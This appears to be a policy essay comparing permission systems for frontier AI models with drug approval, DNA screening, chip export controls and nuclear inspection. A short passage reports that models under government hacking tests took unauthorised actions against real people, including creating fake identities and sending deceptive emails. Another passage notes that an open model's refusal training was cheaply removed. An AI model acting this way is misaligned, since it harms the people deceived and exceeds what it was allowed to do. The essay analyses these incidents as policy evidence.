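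In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The wider membership includes the vice president and Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

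The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of the risks and planned a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The White House already requires developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, before the task force is due to finish.

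### Was it licensing?

The table compares these arrangements with drug approval, using the nine parts of a permission system.

| Part | Drug approval | AI models in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A law and published rules | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Application | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Evidence | Trials by the company | Access to the model |
| Review | FDA staff | Officials from several agencies |
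| Decision | An approval, or a letter listing what is missing | A private go-ahead, as with GPT-5.6 |
| Conditions | Published with the approval | A list of users that officials have screened |
| Monitoring | Compulsory reports of side effects | A reporting system that officials are still building |
| Withdrawal | Usually after notice and a chance for a hearing | An immediate export control |
| Appeal | To a court | No new right under the order |

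The White House has the stronger case on the wording of the order, which does not require a developer to submit a model and sets no penalty for refusing. OpenAI itself described the government's message about GPT-5.6 as a request.

Critics point out that OpenAI received that request two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market, so it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

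The critics' description seems right for June and July, when the two developers could not freely offer their newest models to the public until officials agreed. The system since August is harder to judge, because the framework is secret and a developer may have agreed to a delay without disclosing it.

The government's security concern was also reasonable. In July, during hacking tests, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by a version of GPT-5.6. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, Nolan reports. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary users would have been less likely to see such behaviour, though someone who bypassed the safeguards might have. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos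 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### A quick stop with unclear rules

Supporters of permission systems can take some encouragement from the speed of the June directive. The government stopped public use of Fable within three days of its launch, about as fast as aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. It could do this because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled and had not published the weights.

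The government was much worse at telling developers how to get approval. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew "what the requirements are to get licensed".

Such uncertainty can reduce safety as well as profits. Suppose there are ten plausible precautions, officials care about only one, and a small developer can afford three. If the developer has to guess, there is a 30% chance that its three include the one officials care about. If officials published the requirement, the developer could meet it and save the rest of its money. A large developer could take all ten precautions, or ask its government contacts which one mattered.

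Smaller and open-source companies generally had no part in discussions of the framework. Just Security argues that leading companies can gain from this kind of cooperation because the title of "trusted partner" gives them official approval and access that competitors lack. Within a day of Trump signing the order, lawyers at A&O Shearman were advising companies to contact agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of getting that title.

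Stigler's theory of regulatory capture explains some of this, but not everything. The government hit Anthropic, one of the largest developers, hardest. It also seems to have left open-weight models out of the framework, which spares their developers a review. Nolan reports two opposite worries about that exclusion. One is that customers may prefer models that seem to have government approval, which would hurt open-weight developers. The other is that the government may fail to examine the Chinese open-weight models that concern it most.

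Favouritism is another possible explanation for the treatment of Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute influenced the export controls, and the reported loophole is a plausible reason for the controls. But outsiders can't check whether officials would have treated another company the same way, because the government did not publish its evidence or a standard.

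The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of how far favouritism could go. Before an election, officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and reject its Democratic counterpart, giving only one party early access to a better model. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is why the rules for choosing partners need to be public, even if the tests stay secret.

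### The testing centre

CAISI was supposed to provide technical judgement. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but it became less independent of the White House during 2026.

Around April, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that centre officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the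 US center for AI safety* (2026).

The change may have a practical reason. Several agencies share the work on AI, and a White House official told The Information about coordination problems. Scientists who work close to the president may also get decisions more quickly. But if they no longer publish their findings, outsiders cannot tell, as the judge in the contraceptive case could, when politicians have overruled them.

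Making the centre an independent commission would help but would not guarantee its independence. NRC commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, yet Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

### The need for a statute

A president needs legal authority to require a licence. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. According to Just Security, courts would probably be quick to block a compulsory permit for AI models unless the government could point to a plausible basis in a statute, which the MONITOR Act would provide.

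The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, even inside the United States. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary court review, so officials can use export controls to stop a model quickly, and their decisions are hard to challenge.

Still, it is debatable whether a foreigner who sends questions to a model on an American server has received an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. The government could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as working code for an attack.

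Another limit is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a broad plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. A general licensing requirement for frontier AI models, based on an old export law, would clearly be open to the same challenge. A short ban on one company's model would be easier to defend, especially if officials had evidence of a specific security flaw.

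These limits mostly apply to orders. If officials ask a company to wait and it agrees, there may be no formal decision for a court to review. The company can still argue that the request was really a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. But a developer may be unwilling to sue officials whose approval it needs for its next model.

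### Free speech and due process

The First Amendment could limit an AI licensing law even if Congress passed one. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before people speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the First Amendment did not protect the film. If the same rule covered AI models, the burden of proof would fall on the regulator, whereas in drug approval it falls on the manufacturer.

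Nobody yet knows whether the First Amendment protects AI releases. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech and struck down export licensing for it. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but never issued a new one because the government relaxed its rules. A model's weights are harder to describe as speech than source code, since no human can read them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

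The reason for a restriction is likely to matter more than the technical form of the model. The government would have a good chance of defending a rule that stops a model from breaking into hospital computers, because it targets what the model does, whereas a ban on criticising the president targets what the model says. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of approval. An unpublished framework would make such demands hard to detect.

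The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away someone's property or freedom. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later. They can keep classified evidence secret, but they may have to share the rest. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had been ordered to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. An appeals court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

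A developer that challenges the government in court may also wait months for a final answer, even if it wins its first case. By mid-June 2026 a federal judge had concluded that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration continued to defend the designation in federal court, the Center for American Progress reports.

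### China's registration system

China has published far more of its requirements than the United States has. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Registration is officially called "filing", but it works much like approval because the company normally cannot launch until the regulator accepts its application. The agency had listed 346 registered services by the end of March 2025.

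Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from making a model that refuses almost everything.

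Published criteria therefore let a Chinese developer prepare for review more easily than an American one could in the summer of 2026. But a regulator can still use published criteria for censorship. The Chinese standard's first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system.

China's system is also a poor model for preventing catastrophes. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is far too many if one answer could help someone start a pandemic. The 2023 rules do not cover a company that develops or uses a model internally without offering it to the public.

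### Safeguards for a power to refuse

A government can publish its criteria and still keep the tests secret. Driving examiners do not reveal the exact route, but learners know which mistakes will fail them. An AI regulator could likewise publish a rule that a model must not help an unskilled user break into a well-defended network, while classifying the exercises it uses to check. If the exercises were public, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn from them. The rules should also cover who can become a trusted partner and how long early access may last.

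Deadlines protect companies from a regulator who never answers. The June order's 30 days are a start, but it does not say what happens if officials have not finished by then. Automatically approving the most dangerous models when time runs out would be reckless. Congress could instead let officials extend a review only if they explained in writing what they still had to check and asked a judge for more time.

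Officials should also give written reasons for a refusal and put classified details in a separate document. The company could then fix the problem, and a court or a congressional committee could compare how officials treated different companies. The testers should publish their findings as far as security allows. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work, because the public can question it more easily than the NSA. Such an agency would still need the NSA's help with classified threats.

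Congress could let officials stop an AI model immediately in an emergency and require a court hearing soon afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill would make officials persuade a judge first, which could take too long if a model were already helping attackers. Federal judges already do something similar when they issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side. These orders normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. If officials wrongly stopped a model that earned $50 million a day, a 14-day limit would keep the lost sales to $700 million, compared with about $18 billion for a year's ban.

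The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. That would be a check if judges deferred too much to national security claims, but it would give companies another place to lobby. Congress should probably reserve this power for long bans and leave disputes over individual tests to the courts.

Expiry dates are useful for individual orders but riskier for the regulator's whole authority. If that authority expires, Congress must reconsider a power that officials may have abused, but it may also fail to renew one that people need. In July 2023 Congress let a programme lapse that had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. Inspectors could no longer enforce its security standards, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before. A safer law would make each emergency order expire within weeks and require Congress to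 review the regulator every few years, but keep basic safety duties in force until Congress voted to change them.

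## Developers and countries that never ask

A permit binds only the people who apply for one. A scientist can hide an experiment from the regulator, and a company can work in a country that doesn't require a permit. Once someone has published a method or a model's weights, people can use them without ever dealing with a regulator. These gaps need different remedies, because inspectors may find a hidden laboratory but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

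### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Another woman in the trial gave birth to a third edited baby in 2019.

China's health ministry had forbidden this since 2003, when it told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction. Investigators and journalists later found many points at which somebody could have stopped the trial:

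- It needed approval from an ethics committee. The approval form carried signatures from a private hospital, which said that somebody had forged them.
- He Jiankui wanted couples in which the man had HIV, but Chinese clinics could not treat them. Other people took the blood tests in their place.
- The consent form told the couples that they were joining a project to develop an AIDS vaccine.
- Only a clinic could transfer the embryos, but at least some of the medical staff did not know about the editing.
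- His university gave him unpaid leave from February 2018, and its officials said afterwards that they had known nothing about the trial.
- Several American scientists did know. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected, but no rule obliged him to tell anyone.
- The trial appeared in a public registry only in November 2018, more than a year after it had started.

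In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

Almost every check depended on documents that He Jiankui supplied or on a colleague choosing to speak up. A rule requiring the clinic to confirm the approval directly with the ethics committee would probably have exposed the forged form. A duty on colleagues to report would also have helped. Conditions on research grants would not have helped, because he raised the money himself.

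### Choke points

When regulators cannot watch every laboratory, they may be able to watch the laboratories' suppliers. A choke point is a scarce input or service, such as advanced chips or DNA synthesis, through which a regulator can reach many users. A choke point works best if every dangerous project needs the input, few companies sell it, and nobody can easily make a substitute. The sellers must also be able to recognise a suspicious order.

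In Shenzhen, the fertility clinic would have been a much better choke point than the gene-editing chemicals, because thousands of ordinary laboratories buy those chemicals.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a gene usually send its sequence to a company that makes the DNA. The company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

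Most screening of gene synthesis orders is still voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised since 2009 to screen their orders, and rough estimates usually put their share of the world market at about 80%. The other 20% matters most, because someone avoiding the checks would buy there.

The White House tightened the American rules on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new system. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), check the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least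 eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers. A benchtop machine must not run any job that the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027, and even then it will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

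In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier gets through 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Someone who could try four suppliers without consequences would succeed at least once 73% of the time, so reporting failed attempts matters a great deal. Someone who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed every time, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information vague.

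王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that several American experts doubt the new US policy on synthetic DNA goes far enough. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could evade it by splitting an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it covers benchtop machines only if they are new, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford notes that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. Despite these problems, Endy and Esvelt consider the policy an improvement.

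A law could reach suppliers that don't screen voluntarily. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers. In June 2026 American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, because they now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening.

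The British government published guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but does not require them to. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but American rules give a foreign supplier that sells only at home no reason to change.

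### Dangerous pathogen research

American rules on pathogen experiments also depend mainly on federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends that funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. 科技导报's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy bars seven kinds of work, including reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus and making mirror life.

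Earlier rules covered research on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy covers research based on its possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This includes dangers that nobody thought to list, but makes it less clear which research is covered. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. His concern is reasonable. Of 40 projects that the government paused in 2025, about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

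A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The policy commits officials only to exploring further rules for privately funded research. Private laboratories must already register before they handle pathogens on a separate federal list. This permission system applies to everyone, but it covers only the pathogens on that list.

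### Chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Advanced chips are the main choke point for AI, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Very few companies can make these chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts 1 to 3 companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls.

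The restrictions had a large loophole, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Chips could also reach China after a legal sale elsewhere, as American officials suspect happened with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, the leading chip designer (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

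The investigation began in 2024, and officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 after revelations about an affair raised concerns about national security. Johnson reports that one of the people involved was a Megaspeed associate who had helped broker the deals. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but officials have not established that Megaspeed broke the law.

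The Commerce Department closed much of the rental loophole on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

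"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that limit. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that American laws use to define a frontier model, so the limit is low enough to prevent renters from doing the largest training runs.

Enforcing a limit on chip exports is harder than writing one. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows what the chips are for, and a buyer can conceal its identity through a front company. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Yang (2026) found in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that even institutions on an American blacklist had obtained such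 chips.

### Cheaper training and published weights

Chip controls also weaken when developers learn to do more with fewer chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, one of the best open-weight models of its time. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 Nvidia made to comply with earlier export rules. A renter could do that work in about five months with the 760 chips allowed before the new rule applies. The training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European Union's threshold for extra duties.

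Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that chip controls and legal thresholds both assume that better models come mainly from larger training runs, but companies had begun to improve models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Belfield made the same assumption and admitted that his proposals would be much less attractive if it proved false. Chip controls still have some effect, because long reasoning and running thousands of agents at once also require chips.

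Published weights, such as V3's, are the harder problem. Before release, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2023 researchers undid this training in one of Meta's open models for less than $200. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead left texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model was much harder to retrain for misuse, although it could still use such information if someone included it in a question.

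Many people have good reasons to want open weights. Outside researchers can study the models, small companies can build on them without asking permission, and no government can switch them off, which matters more after the summer of 2026. In 2024 the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead.

If a regulator blocks a dangerous ability in its own country's models and a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability six months later, the permit requirement has delayed the ability's release by six months. That delay can be valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare vaccines. A permit requirement protects people for longer when other countries apply the same rule.

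### An inspectorate and a treaty

Nuclear control is the usual model for a shared rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

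Belfield proposes an equivalent of each. An International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI, set standards for national regulators and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would audit a random sample.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as Germany and Japan to go without nuclear weapons.

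India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq remained in the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of it was at a site they had been visiting for years, but they had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but countries can decline to sign it.

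Inspectors can also detect a problem without being able to stop it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors who had measured Iran's highly enriched uranium to within a kilogram could no longer verify where it was.

An AI treaty would offer a weaker bargain. Access to chips is a strong incentive for a country that cannot make them, but China is building its own chip industry and would have less to lose by staying outside. The United States would also have to accept inspections of its own companies, which the NPT does not require of the nuclear powers. But China and the United States might agree to limits if each feared losing control of its models and could check on the other.

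### What inspectors can count

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are unusually convenient for nuclear inspectors to look for because they are rare, radioactive, very hard to make and impossible to copy. IAEA inspectors weigh, seal and film the material. The agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb.

Chips come closest to this. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26%, but 100 chips are much less useful than 1,000.

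Counting chips does not show what they are computing. The same data centre can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather. Belfield discusses a scheme in which inspectors send randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge that an idle chip could answer in time and a busy one could not. This could reveal, without exposing trade secrets, that a chip was working when its owner had declared it idle, but not whether a declared training run was safe. Once trained, a model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive.

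Biological weapons are harder for inspectors to control because pathogens multiply. A weight limit, such as 8 kilograms, doesn't work when someone can grow a stock from one vial. Vaccine plants and weapons plants also use much of the same equipment. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, blamed tainted meat. Foreign governments suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

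### Preventive policing and its dangers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued that if destructive technology became easy enough, controls on suppliers would fail and only two remedies would be general enough. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from committing a prohibited act, and the world would need a way to stop states from committing such acts themselves.

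To show what the first could involve, he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and flags anything suspicious for an officer, who reviews it and decides whether to send the police.

Bostrom warned that the panopticon could entrench a despot, let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone, or make ordinary life unbearable. He also warned that even an unused capacity for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk. Stronger global governance has a similar danger, since people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad, and no rival state could resist it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that permanent global tyranny would be a catastrophe on the scale of those that world government was meant to prevent, and he put its probability over the next thousand years at 5%. Bostrom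 argued that a vulnerable world would provide some reason to build the panopticon, but he did not recommend building it, because other considerations might outweigh that reason.

Mass surveillance also has the practical weakness of producing many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a catastrophe, and the software flags 99% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and 8 million innocent people, so more than 99.9% of the alarms are false. Screening a million people who order synthetic DNA would produce only 1,000 false alarms at the same error rate, and an official could check each purchase without watching anyone's home. Governments should exhaust such controls before considering general surveillance. Bostrom's scenario would become relevant if anyone could cause a catastrophe with materials that everyone already has, but no technology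 today makes that possible.

### When permission leaks

Some dangerous projects will get past even good controls. In the three-layer model of defence, permits lower the chance that a catastrophe starts, while response and resilience limit the harm that follows. These later layers work against an accident in a licensed laboratory, an attack by a group that never applied for a permit, or a natural outbreak, so they don't depend on identifying the source of the danger in advance.

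Early warning helps most against a pandemic. If infections double every week, officials who notice an outbreak six weeks sooner face a sixty-fourth as many cases. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater samples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US biosecurity system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

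Vaccines take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days. Until a vaccine is ready, people need protection that does not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as good masks for essential workers, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, and regards DNA screening as one tool among many.

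Preparation may also discourage attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with detection, identifying the attacker and rapid response. A government has much less to gain from starting an outbreak if it expects its enemies to contain it quickly and discover who caused it. A doomsday cult might not be deterred, and deterrence does not prevent accidents.

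Bostrom has argued since 2002 for "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. An AI developer could, for example, give hospitals, banks and power companies a model that finds software flaws before releasing it to everyone. The American government's "trusted partner" arrangement had this purpose. Early access helps only if defenders can fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model, and a small hospital may need months to update its equipment.

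Protective research can also be hard to distinguish from dangerous research. Scientists have defended gain-of-function experiments as a way to predict pandemics and design vaccines. Funders can favour work that protects people without creating the hazard, such as better air filters, tests that detect any virus, and studies that use individual mirror molecules to learn how to stop a mirror bacterium.
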